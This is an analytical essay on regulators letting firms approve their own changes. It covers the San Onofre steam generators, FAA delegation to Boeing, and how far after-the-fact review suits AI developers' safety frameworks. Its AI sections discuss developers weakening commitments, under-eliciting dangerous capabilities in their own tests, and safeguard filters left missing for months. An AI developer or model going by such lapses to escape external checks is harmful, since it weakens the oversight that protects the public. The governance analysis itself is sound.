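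Friends of the Earth also objected that Edison had asked bidders for a design that would need no amendment. Dean quoted the staff's answer that a change conforming to the criteria "demonstrates the continued adequate protection" of the public. San Onofre is a difficult case for that argument because the NRC said the new generators conformed, yet the special inspection team called the loss of tube integrity "a serious safety issue".

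### A wrong determination or a wrong design

Edison's design was certainly wrong, whereas its determination was poorly documented and may or may not have been wrong.

The two are harder to separate than the staff suggested, because a determination relies on the design calculations. The new generators proved far more likely to leak than anyone had predicted, so in hindsight they arguably met the second criterion, on the likelihood of malfunctions. The Inspector General reported that the special inspection team discussed citing Edison on those grounds but settled on the design-control violation.

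In effect, the NRC judged the determination by what Edison's engineers could have known at the time, which is fair to the engineers.

### Whether a stricter review would have caught the error

A better record would not have helped much, because the flow speeds would still have been wrong even if Edison had listed and justified all 14 missing methods. The periodic change summary would have come too late to help.

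A larger sample would not have helped either, because the inspectors had already picked the right file. Reading more files in the same two weeks would have left less time for this one.

More training might have helped the inspectors recognise errors, at least those in the paperwork, such as the missing methods. The inspector on the steam generator file said he might have probed further with the experience he gained later. But a senior manager told the Inspector General that 50.59 inspections are not meant to find design flaws, and finding this one took a specialist team that built its own computer model.

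Prior review by the NRC is the most plausible remedy, and the 2012 investigation gives it some support. The investigators' model showed high flow speeds roughly where the tubes had worn. Reviewers who built a similar model before installation would have had good reason to question Mitsubishi's figures. A comparison with other plants might also have worried them, because flow conditions in the new generators seem to have been outside the range in which earlier generators had run successfully.

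However, several things suggest that an ordinary amendment review would probably have missed the error:

- The 2012 team knew that the tubes had worn and where. Reviewers in 2008 would have had thousands of pages and no leak to guide them.
- In 2015 the NRC's review guidance was still vague about how closely to examine vibration in steam generator tubes, and the available design tools did not fully cover this type of instability.
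- Mitsubishi had a 2002 report in which its code agreed well with both the independent software and a French experiment. The special inspection team was not convinced by this evidence, but reviewers with no reason for suspicion might have been.
- If a change of stress-analysis code had triggered the amendment, reviewers would naturally have concentrated on stress, not on the separate code for flow.
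- The NRC did spend a year reviewing two narrower amendments for the same generators, and nobody noticed a problem.

An amendment review would also have come late. Mitsubishi finished building the Unit 2 generators in April 2008, two months before Edison applied for the amendments it did need. Finding the flaw then might have saved the plant, but Edison would already have had two finished generators it couldn't use.

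The best chance of catching the error came earlier, in the design work. NRC rules required Edison to have the design checked by people who had not produced it. Edison had good reason to be strict, because its audits of Mitsubishi in 2004 and 2005 had found weaknesses in Mitsubishi's design controls. Edison placed Mitsubishi under extra oversight, found more problems in October 2005 and February 2006, and ended the extra oversight that May. Mitsubishi designed the generators in 2004 and 2005, largely during this period. The NRC did not inspect Mitsubishi's design or manufacturing work at the time.

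A heavier penalty would probably have made little difference, because Edison already had a strong financial reason to get the design right. It lost a $670 million investment and both reactors about nine years before their licences expired, a far larger loss than the fines regulators usually impose.

### What the NRC changed

The staff's review led to 17 actions, which the NRC (2015) said would "enhance what are already effective tools". Many concerned public meetings, internal communication and the handling of long shutdowns. Dapas and colleagues described the following plans for 50.59 and for checking large replacements:

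- **Industry guidance.** The NRC would warn firms about a misleading sentence in the working guidance, which Edison had quoted in its evaluation. A firm could read it as permission to compare a new method with some other approved method instead of the one in its safety analysis report.
- **Screening.** A second notice would remind firms to address every relevant change of method, and would make clear that even a simple hand calculation can count as a method.
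- **Training.** NRC staff would attend workshops on 50.59, followed by formal initial and continuing courses.
- **Inspection procedures.** The staff would consider revising the procedures for steam generator replacements and other major modifications.
- **Change summaries.** Headquarters would get clearer instructions for reviewing them, a plan that the agency overtook in 2016 by ending the reviews.
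- **Steam generator designs.** New guidance would help reviewers and inspectors judge whether a design was close enough to ones that had already worked. If it wasn't, specialists would examine it in detail.
- **Manufacturers.** The NRC would try out inspections of design work at suppliers' factories while they were building major components.

The staff did not change the rule. They also decided against adding inspection hours for 50.59, partly because the hours would have to come from other inspections. A region could still request extra time for an unusually complex change. The first five plans would mainly improve determinations and the NRC's checks on them. Only the last two addressed the kind of mistake that ruined the generators. The factory inspections began as a pilot, with no commitment to continue them.

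## How the FAA oversees approvals it has delegated

An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who approves a redesigned part may be acting for the FAA, the aviation regulator, rather than for the manufacturer. Edison's engineers at San Onofre were acting for Edison when they decided that the new steam generators needed no approval.

Federal law allows the head of the FAA to delegate certification work to a "qualified private person", according to *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the FAA notice that created the present system. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA delegates this work to a company, which selects employees, whom the FAA calls unit members, to do it. Boeing's unit members inspect aircraft, decide what to do about parts that don't match the approved design, and issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual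 aircraft to fly.

A nuclear firm may approve any change that meets none of the eight criteria, whereas a company with an ODA may perform only the functions that the FAA has listed. The FAA can also take back this power more easily than the NRC, which normally acts against a firm after finding a violation. The FAA may suspend or end an ODA "for any reason".

### What the company must do

eCFR's *Subpart D—Organization Designation Authorization* gives the current rules, which are in Part 183 of the aviation regulations. Before granting an ODA, the FAA must approve the company's procedures manual. The manual lists the authorised functions and their limits, explains how members of the company's ODA unit will perform those functions, and sets out training, record-keeping and the company's audits of the unit.

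The manual must also identify which of its parts the company may change without FAA approval. The FAA must approve all other changes to the manual before they take effect. If a change in staff, premises or organisation might affect the unit's ability to perform a function, unit members must stop performing that function until the FAA has approved the change. The FAA can also reserve particular findings for itself, and no unit member may issue an approval that depends on those findings until the FAA has made them.

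The company must keep most records for as long as it holds the ODA, but there are important exceptions:

| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Data supporting the approval of a design | As long as it holds the ODA |
| Unit members' names, qualifications and training | As long as it holds the ODA |
| The company's audits of its unit, and any corrections | Five years |
| Reported problems in service with things the unit approved | Five years |
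| Data supporting the airworthiness certificate of a newly built aircraft of an existing design | Two years |

The last retention period is short for a product that airlines may fly for 25 years. By the time a slow-growing defect appears, the company may have legally discarded the file showing why a unit member considered the aircraft sound.

Under Part 183, the company must submit any report that the FAA requires to supervise it, and FAA staff may inspect its facilities, products, procedures and records at any time. Part 183 has no direct equivalent of the nuclear industry's periodic change summary.

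The company's duties continue after an approval. It must monitor problems reported in service and tell the FAA about any condition the agency might judge unsafe, or any product the company approved that doesn't meet the airworthiness rules. It must then investigate as the FAA requires, report the results, and supply the information needed for a fix. For example, if a unit member approves a cabin bracket and airlines later find cracks in it, the company must report the cracks without waiting for an inspector to discover them, even if the report reveals that the original approval was a mistake.

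### How the FAA decides what to inspect

Each company with an ODA has an FAA oversight team, officially called an organization management team. Depending on the company's work, the team may include engineers, manufacturing inspectors, and specialists in maintenance or flight operations. The team follows Order 8100.15C, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*, which the FAA issued on October 1, 2025.

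The previous version of the Order required a large inspection at fixed intervals and annual supervision records. The new version replaces both with checks spread through the year, according to FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), a guide to the revision. The team plans these checks over a "surveillance window" of one to four years. FAA's *Risk Based Decision Making Process for Minimum ODA Holder Surveillance Activities* explains the calculation.

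The team first puts the company in one of two levels. Companies that certify new aircraft designs or hold production powers are in Level 1, because their mistakes could affect more of the aviation system. The team then answers twelve questions about the company, scoring each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and multiplies each score by a fixed weight:

performance value = Σ (answer × weight)

The factor with the highest weight, 5, is whether managers support the ODA's requirements. Workload has a weight of 4, and freedom from interference has a weight of 2. The weights add up to 28, so the total can range from 28 to 140.

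| Performance value | Risk | Window for Level 1 | Window for Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 112 | Low | 3 years | 4 years |
| 56 to 112 | Medium | 2 years | 3 years |
| Below 56 | High | 1 year | 1 year |

These thresholds are lenient. A company enters the high-risk group only if its weighted average answer is below 2 out of 5. Suppose a Level 1 manufacturer gets full marks on all but two questions. It loses 8 points because its managers interfere with unit members, and another 4 because its poor work under the ODA has led to a potentially unsafe condition. It still scores 128, so the FAA would rate it low-risk and give it the longest window available to a Level 1 company.

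Even in a three-year window, the team must check each authorised function at least once a year in every relevant discipline, such as structures or electrical systems, and may add checks if it notices problems. It also examines eight elements of the company's system, including its records, training and internal audits. But the formula sets the required minimum, and an agency short of inspectors may not do much more.

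The minimum number of checks on a function depends on how serious a failure would be, how many known problems the company has left uncorrected, and how many unit members perform the function. In one FAA example, 25 unit members issue replacement airworthiness certificates, so the team must carry out at least three checks (10 per cent of 25, rounded up). For higher-risk functions, the percentage can reach 40.

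The FAA uses the number of unit members as a stand-in for workload. The 25 people in the example would need three checks whether they issued 100 certificates or 10,000. The sample is therefore a poor guide to what share of approvals the FAA has examined, and the NRC's samples have the same weakness.

Counting only uncorrected problems sensibly rewards prompt correction, but it would also make a company that makes and fixes the same kind of mistake every year look as good as one that never makes it. In the same example, inspectors and the company find ten problems in a year, two of them systemic, and the company fixes them all. That puts the company in the best of five categories, alongside companies with no problems.

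The new Order also makes on-site checks by FAA engineers optional. The FAA's guide addresses whether there will be more surveillance overall, but says only that the amount will better match each company's performance.

Companies had until October 1, 2026 to submit revised manuals, and the oversight teams have until January 1, 2027 to approve them. A team that cannot meet its deadline must begin the process of suspending the ODA, although managers can grant extensions. As of early December 2026, the new system was about fourteen months old, too new to judge whether it finds more errors than the old one.

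### Protecting the employees who sign

A unit member who refuses to approve an aircraft may delay a delivery that their employer wants. Part 183 has long required companies to prevent interference with unit members' work. Congress strengthened this protection in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that investigators linked to the plane's flight-control software.

The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) explains the law's definition of interference. A manager interferes by pressing an inspector to sign or by punishing the inspector for complaining. Other duties that conflict with the inspector's work for the FAA also count as interference, whatever the manager intended. Supervisors at companies that make airliners can be fined personally for interference.

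The company must survey its unit members anonymously every year about unreported interference and pass each allegation to the FAA within two business days of learning of it. The company then has 30 days to investigate and 15 more to report its conclusion. The FAA's oversight team has up to 30 days to propose a response, and a second FAA team has 30 days to check it. The oversight team then has 15 days to reply to the company. Even without extensions, an employee could therefore wait 120 days to learn whether the FAA accepts the company's account.

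The company conducts the first investigation of its own managers, which is an obvious weakness. An employee can go directly to the FAA, and the company is not allowed to forbid this, but the FAA may then ask the company to investigate. One purpose of the second FAA team is to correct for this weakness by checking that the facts support any finding of no interference.

The FAA's *Crosswalk*, a list of the policies that the new Order absorbed, shows that most of these protections are now in the Order. The Order also includes two others from 2021: the FAA must approve the unit members chosen by companies that certify aircraft designs, and it assigns advisers to some of them. In 2025 the FAA also drafted a requirement for ethics training. The advisers may be the most useful of these measures because they give an engineer who is unsure about an approval someone outside the company to ask.

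The rules had not worked well at Boeing by 2024. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, an audit published that October by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not made Boeing give enough detail about alleged undue pressure, and that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its decisions. FAA managers had even started a request to expand Boeing's delegated functions without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way.

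Earlier in 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported on Boeing. AirInsight notes that the panel reviewed 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and some interviewees doubted the company's system for reporting safety concerns. The panel thought Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but thought managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough.

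The panel has good evidence of what employees believed. Those beliefs matter because an inspector who expects retaliation may sign an approval even if no one applies pressure. The evidence cannot show how many approvals were wrong as a result. Finding out would require re-examining a sample of the approvals, preferably including some by unit members who had reported pressure.

### Twenty years of critical audits

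Auditors have criticised the FAA's supervision of delegated work for more than twenty years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the FAA monitored its designees inconsistently. The DOT inspector general made a related criticism in *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011).

Four years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* found that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee ODAs. One recommendation, *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015), was that the FAA help its teams choose what to inspect. The agency was already developing a risk-based process and hoped to introduce it in the following months, according to AIN's *DOT IG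 Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015). The current process took effect in October 2025, about ten years after the audit.

Staffing is still a problem. In March 2026 the DOT's deputy inspector general, Mitch Behm, told Congress that a shortage of inspectors made it hard for the FAA to complete all its required safety inspections and retain institutional knowledge (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026). Behm was describing FAA inspectors in general, so his testimony does not show how short-staffed the ODA teams are. But delegation is supposed to free FAA staff for more important work, and an agency short of inspectors will be tempted to delegate more while supervising less.

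The 2024 audit, which has the most detailed numbers, covered Boeing's production of the 737 and 787. Production overlaps with the ODA because unit members inspect finished aircraft and can certify them. FAA policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. FAA inspectors carried out more than 300, but the production problems continued.

The auditors thought the inspectors made poor choices about what to examine. Inspectors relied on their own experience and on whatever was happening on the factory floor that day. They usually came on weekdays during the first shift, so they missed tasks that Boeing performed at other times, such as pressurising the aircraft. Boeing had data on rework in 787 final assembly by area, worker and shift, but FAA staff didn't ask for it when they assessed the risks there.

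The two aircraft have more than 6,800 final assembly processes between them. If each of 300 audits had covered a different process, the FAA would have examined fewer than one in twenty over the three years. Nobody could tell how many it did examine, because its database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it. The FAA therefore could not calculate how often Boeing failed.

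The NRC counted its samples, but the FAA keeps no such count. An FAA inspector planning next month's work therefore cannot tell whether colleagues have checked a process ten times without finding a fault or have never looked at it. The FAA could fix this with little effort by recording every process that an inspector examines.

The new Order addresses some of these criticisms for ODA oversight by making teams plan their checks by function and record them in a shared system. It does not by itself change how the FAA audits factories, which a different order covers.

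### Penalties and withdrawn powers at Boeing

Over the past decade the FAA has fined Boeing, withdrawn some of its delegated powers, and limited how many aircraft it could build.

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Settled a group of cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke its commitments |
| November 2019 | Took over all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
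| February 2021 | Collected $5.4 million for broken commitments under the 2015 settlement, and $1.21 million for two other cases |
| February 2022 | Took over all airworthiness certificates for the 787 |
| January 2024 | Grounded some 737 MAX aircraft and limited production after a panel blew out in flight |
| September 2025 | Proposed a fine of $3.1 million, and let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks |
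| July 2026 | Returned full authority over both aircraft's certificates |

In the 2015 settlement, Boeing promised to introduce a safety management system, a formal way of finding and reducing hazards before they cause accidents. It also made commitments about complying with FAA rules. By 2021 the FAA had concluded that Boeing had missed some of its targets. The agency collected less than a quarter of the $24 million it had threatened to charge.

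The two other cases settled in 2021 both included allegations that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members. The $3.1 million fine proposed in 2025 was partly for the same kind of pressure. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. That fine covered conduct between September 2023 and February 2024, at least two and a half years after the 2021 penalties.

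During this period the FAA never withdrew Boeing's whole ODA. Boeing's unit members kept most of their functions, including engineering approvals, while FAA inspectors issued the certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency renewed the ODA for three years from June 2025.

The January 2024 accident suggests that withdrawing a delegated power does not necessarily solve the problem. A panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX because factory workers had reinstalled it without its bolts. Boeing had delivered the aircraft at the end of October 2023, almost four years after the FAA took over issuing the certificates, so the FAA presumably issued this one, rather than a member of Boeing's unit. But the error came much earlier in the process than this final check, and an inspector looking at the finished cabin could not have seen the missing bolts.

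### How Boeing got its powers back

When the DOT auditors reported in October 2024, the FAA had no criteria for deciding whether to return Boeing's authority. Without criteria, a company doesn't know what it must improve, and the regulator may find it hard to resist pressure to return the authority early.

Eleven months later the FAA began a trial in which it and Boeing took weekly turns performing the final checks and issuing certificates for the 737 MAX and 787. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the FAA concluded both sides were making similar findings. On July 17, 2026, the agency announced that Boeing would resume full responsibility the following week.

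This was a better test than most regulators make of the firms they oversee. The two groups checked the same kinds of aircraft from the same factories, so a large difference in findings would probably have meant that one group was stricter. The trial lasted about ten months, with roughly 20 weeks for each group. Published counts would have made it more convincing, because similar results are much more informative if each group found about four faults per aircraft than if each found almost none.

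Boeing's unit members also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they had good reason to be careful and their managers had good reason not to interfere. Similar findings during a trial are therefore weak evidence of how the unit will behave in three years, when a delivery is late and nobody is making the comparison. The FAA could repeat the comparison for a few randomly chosen weeks each year. Even then, two inspectors can agree about a finished aircraft and both miss a defect hidden behind its walls, as the missing bolts showed.

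Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said that returning the certificates would let government inspectors concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing. That is a good reason for the decision if the inspectors do move to earlier stages and the FAA targets its factory audits better than it did before 2024.

By the summer of 2026 the FAA had also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47. It still has some control over further increases. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on November 23 that Boeing must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from its new 737 line and speed up production.

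### Fines against withdrawal of authority

The fines seem to have had little effect. Those in the table total about $22 million over ten years if Boeing pays the 2025 proposal in full. That is less than the price of one new 737 MAX. Boeing failed to meet some of its 2015 commitments even with $24 million at stake, and the FAA alleged undue pressure again after penalising it for the same thing. There is no sign that the fines changed how Boeing ran its factories, though it might have behaved worse without them.

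The FAA also chooses not to fine many violations. If a manufacturer promptly reports an inadvertent breach, stops it and develops a thorough fix, the agency waives the penalty. This is probably wise, because a firm's own staff are the most likely to find its mistakes. But it makes the number and size of fines poor measures of how often a company breaks the rules.

Withdrawing authority had a more definite effect, because it works even if the company's attitude doesn't change. From November 2019, Boeing's managers could no longer get a 737 MAX certified by pressuring a Boeing employee to issue the certificate. They could still pressure unit members who did other work, as the 2025 allegation suggests. Boeing also had to earn back the authority to issue certificates, and the weekly trial let the FAA observe whether it had done so.

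It is much less clear that losing this authority made Boeing build better aircraft. After the panel blew out, Boeing's chief financial officer admitted that "for years, we prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory" over doing the work properly. By then, Boeing had gone four years without authority to certify the 737 MAX and almost two without it for the 787. If losing that authority had been a strong incentive, the factories should have improved sooner.

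Boeing's final checks had apparently improved by 2026, but by then it had also faced the production limit, lawsuits, a federal criminal case, a change of chief executive and intense public attention. Any of these might explain the improvement. The production limit seems the strongest pressure, since it directly restricts how many aircraft a company can sell, but for much of 2024 Boeing was building fewer than the permitted 38 a month anyway. No similar manufacturer faced only fines or only a loss of authority, so the effects can't be separated.

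On this evidence, withdrawal is the better sanction when a regulator no longer trusts a firm's judgement, mainly because it protects the public while the firm improves. But it takes a lot of the regulator's staff time. The FAA had to inspect and certify every new 737 MAX for almost six years, while it was also supposed to be supervising Boeing's other approvals. It could manage that for one function at one manufacturer, but withdrawing Boeing's entire ODA would have required enough engineers and inspectors to replace the whole unit. The FAA didn't have them, and Boeing's managers surely knew that.

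## When review after the change is enough

Regulators who let firms approve their own changes, and check some of them later, rely on an argument that they seldom set out in full. It has six premises:

1. Most changes are too minor to justify review in advance.
2. The firm knows more about its product than the regulator does.
3. A stable baseline lets a later reviewer tell whether the firm's determination was right.
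4. Wrong determinations come to light.
5. The firm can reverse a wrong change before it does serious harm.
6. Sanctions make it worth the firm's while to be careful.

If changes are minor and firms know their own plants, prior review is a poor use of a regulator's time. The other four premises make it safe to skip that review. Heavier penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection, but neither penalties nor detection can repair an irreversible mistake.

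### Few revisions, and mostly not minor

The best evidence that most changes are minor comes from nuclear plants, where about 99 in 100 screenings lead to no evaluation. But the firms themselves decide which changes are minor, so this figure reflects their own judgment.

AI safety frameworks change much less often. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions, the latest in July 2026. A web page that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2 still listed that version as current. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023 and version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sixteen months later. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Together, the three companies have published at least eleven revisions.

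At the five hours that an NRC inspector gets for each determination, one person could read all eleven revisions in 55 hours, so a reviewer has no need to take a sample of them. Most are also far from trivial, as Anthropic's eight show:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is well short of a threshold; extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
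| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the list of thieves that its security must be able to stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, power to request outside reviews of its risk reports |
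| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; allowed fewer staff to see complete risk reports |

Seven of the eight altered a capability threshold or a safeguard. Only version 3.2 was purely about oversight.

OpenAI's single revision was not minor either, but accounts of it differed widely. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Both accounts may be fair. The 2023 version rated a model's risk after counting its safeguards, so some of the change was in the labels. Readers have to compare the two texts to find out how much.

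### Decisions that never appear as revisions

Sampling could also be useful for checking decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as a developer's decision that an edit to its framework is minor. In May 2025, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to a footnote about whom a certain security standard does not have to protect against. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company applied that standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The change was substantive, though Anthropic's reasons for it may be good. It thought outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it than by stealing it, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

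The company's labels for version 3.1 were inconsistent. Anthropic (2026) described two "minor updates" on its policy web page that did not significantly change the policy, but wrote in the policy's changelog that one of them involved "some substantive changes". The old wording referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is probably harder to double. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research while the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

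Developers also decide whether a new model needs a fresh assessment. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. If staff estimate a 3.8-fold rise, the model does not need a full assessment under the compute threshold, but if their estimate is 6 per cent too low, it does.

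Deciding that a tested model falls below a threshold can be just as delicate. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage as an extra precaution.

Someone must also judge whether the wording of a commitment permits a release. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also proposes changes to the policy and approves releases. The policy's chapter on governance doesn't require the officer to publish these interpretations. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, although on one reading the company should have amended the policy first. It thought the new tests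 were better and rewrote the ambiguous passage.

If a developer made 200 such decisions a year, a reviewer could read them all in about 1,000 hours. A two-reactor nuclear site makes almost five times as many determinations, but inspectors can choose which to review from a list. No AI developer seems to publish such a list, and that is a bigger difficulty than the volume of decisions. If the developer logged each decision and its reasons at the time, a reviewer could read every decision behind a major release and a random sample of the others.

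### What the firm knows, and what it may prefer not to know

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), a classic economic analysis, compares making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their conduct beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. If firms know much more than the government, a rule written in advance is likely to require the wrong precautions, and society may do better to let firms choose their own and hold them liable for any harm they cause.

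Self-approval applies the same reasoning, except that a regulator can object to a change before anyone is hurt. It also resembles what Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call management-based regulation, in which the government requires firms to analyse a hazard and plan how to control it, but lets them choose the means. Their paper, *Management-Based Regulation*, argues that this suits industries in which firms differ greatly and the government can't easily measure results, with examples including food contamination and chemical accidents. Catastrophic risk from AI fits this description well, since nobody can measure how well a company prevents a disaster that has not yet happened. An AI safety framework is much like one of these plans, though developers began writing theirs voluntarily.

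The same article contains the strongest objection. A firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards that an inspector would miss, and those are also the hazards that it can most easily hide. It may even prefer not to look. In one of their examples, planning gives a firm a 10 per cent chance of discovering something worth $1 million to it, and a 10 per cent chance of discovering something that benefits only the public and that the regulator will force it to do at a cost of $2 million. The firm's expected gain is:

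0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm therefore does better by not planning at all, although it would have planned if there had been no regulation.

An AI developer faces a similar temptation if its framework requires expensive safeguards once a test reveals a dangerous capability, because a half-hearted test is less likely to reveal one. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. There is no sign that Anthropic did this to stay below a threshold, but the error made the tests less likely to trigger safeguards.

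Later research on management-based regulation has not removed the doubt. Coglianese and Nash (2006) found relatively few empirical studies and surprisingly little effort to combine the studies' results. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Starobin (2020) set out the conditions in which this kind of regulation was likely to work, along with its disadvantages.

The premise is true of AI, since developers know more about their models than governments do. But it supports after-the-fact review less than it seems to, because many revisions are decisions about how much risk is acceptable, and on that question a developer has no special knowledge and a large financial interest. Anthropic comes close to conceding this when it writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether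 those arguments are adequate.

### A baseline that the firm can rewrite

At a nuclear plant, the reviewer compares a change with the safety analysis report, using eight criteria that the firm cannot amend. Two engineers may disagree about whether a new pump makes an accident more likely, but they apply the same criteria. When an AI firm revises its framework, it changes the standard itself. A nuclear firm would be in the same position if it could replace "more than a minimal increase" with "more than double" and then approve its pump.

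Anthropic's promise to pause shows how this affects a reviewer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its main reason for the change is that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

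That is a serious argument, and it could persuade a reviewer. But the same release may comply with the 2026 text and breach the 2023 text, and a reviewer can't tell from the documents which text should apply. Compliance with the 2026 text is also harder to check, because Anthropic replaced its lists of required controls for future models, which it says had proved too rigid, with a requirement for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained.

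Commitments also move between documents. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI decided to use its terms of service and usage monitoring, instead of its framework, to address the risk of models manipulating people. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risk areas. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a separate roadmap, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. A reviewer who read only the numbered versions of the main policies would miss these changes.

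A reviewer could make the baseline steadier by judging each model against the framework in force when the developer began testing it. Marked-up comparisons of successive versions would also help. As of May 2026, Anthropic offered these for four of its seven revisions, but not for the 2024 and February 2026 rewrites, where readers need them most. Even a complete set would show only what had changed, not whether the change was small enough for a firm to make alone. The NRC set that limit for the nuclear industry in 1999, but nobody has set one for AI frameworks.

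### How long a mistake can last

Coglianese and Lazer give evidence that errors may not come to light. In the late 1990s, American food regulators began requiring processors to write plans for controlling contamination. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor about once a year, and roughly half the time the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running. Three years into the programme, most processors' plans still broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but few could judge whether a plan was well designed. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan. Firms that changed their plans could then expect another long wait for review.

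The fish inspections did at least find the bad plans, which is the best argument for later review. AI developers have found some of their own mistakes too. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had been missing from the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, says the gap lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale in its headline. In February, while the filters were missing, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since corrected the rating to low.

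This was a failure to apply a safeguard, not a bad revision, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But the company missed the fault in its own systems for most of a year, despite having every reason to look for it. An outsider with a copy of the policy could not have found it.

Nuclear firms file their change summaries every 24 months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 73 days later. At that pace, a developer would release ten models in one reporting interval. Anthropic made all eight revisions of its policy within 21 months, so a single filing could have covered all of them, including the rewrite that dropped the original promise to pause.

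Anthropic already does better than this voluntarily. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which is in effect a periodic change summary. But six months is long enough for two or three releases, so a summary with each major model release would be more useful than one on a fixed schedule.

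### What a developer can take back

Many self-approved changes are easy to reverse, which is the best reason to tolerate a few mistakes. A plant can restore an old procedure in an afternoon, but at San Onofre reversal came too late.

A developer can restore a deleted clause even faster than a plant can restore a procedure, but this doesn't undo what the company did while the clause was missing. The steps that a weaker framework might permit differ greatly in how far the developer can take them back:

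| Step | Can the developer reverse it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a commitment | Yes, by restoring the text | Any models released in the meantime |
| Offering a model through its own servers | Yes, by restricting access | Whatever users have already learned or built |
| Training a more dangerous model for internal use | Partly, by locking it away or deleting it | Any copy that a thief has taken, and any harm the model did inside the company |
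| Releasing a model's weights | No | Copies that anyone can run and modify |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and pass it on to others, so a company that regrets the release can do little more than stop distributing its own copy.

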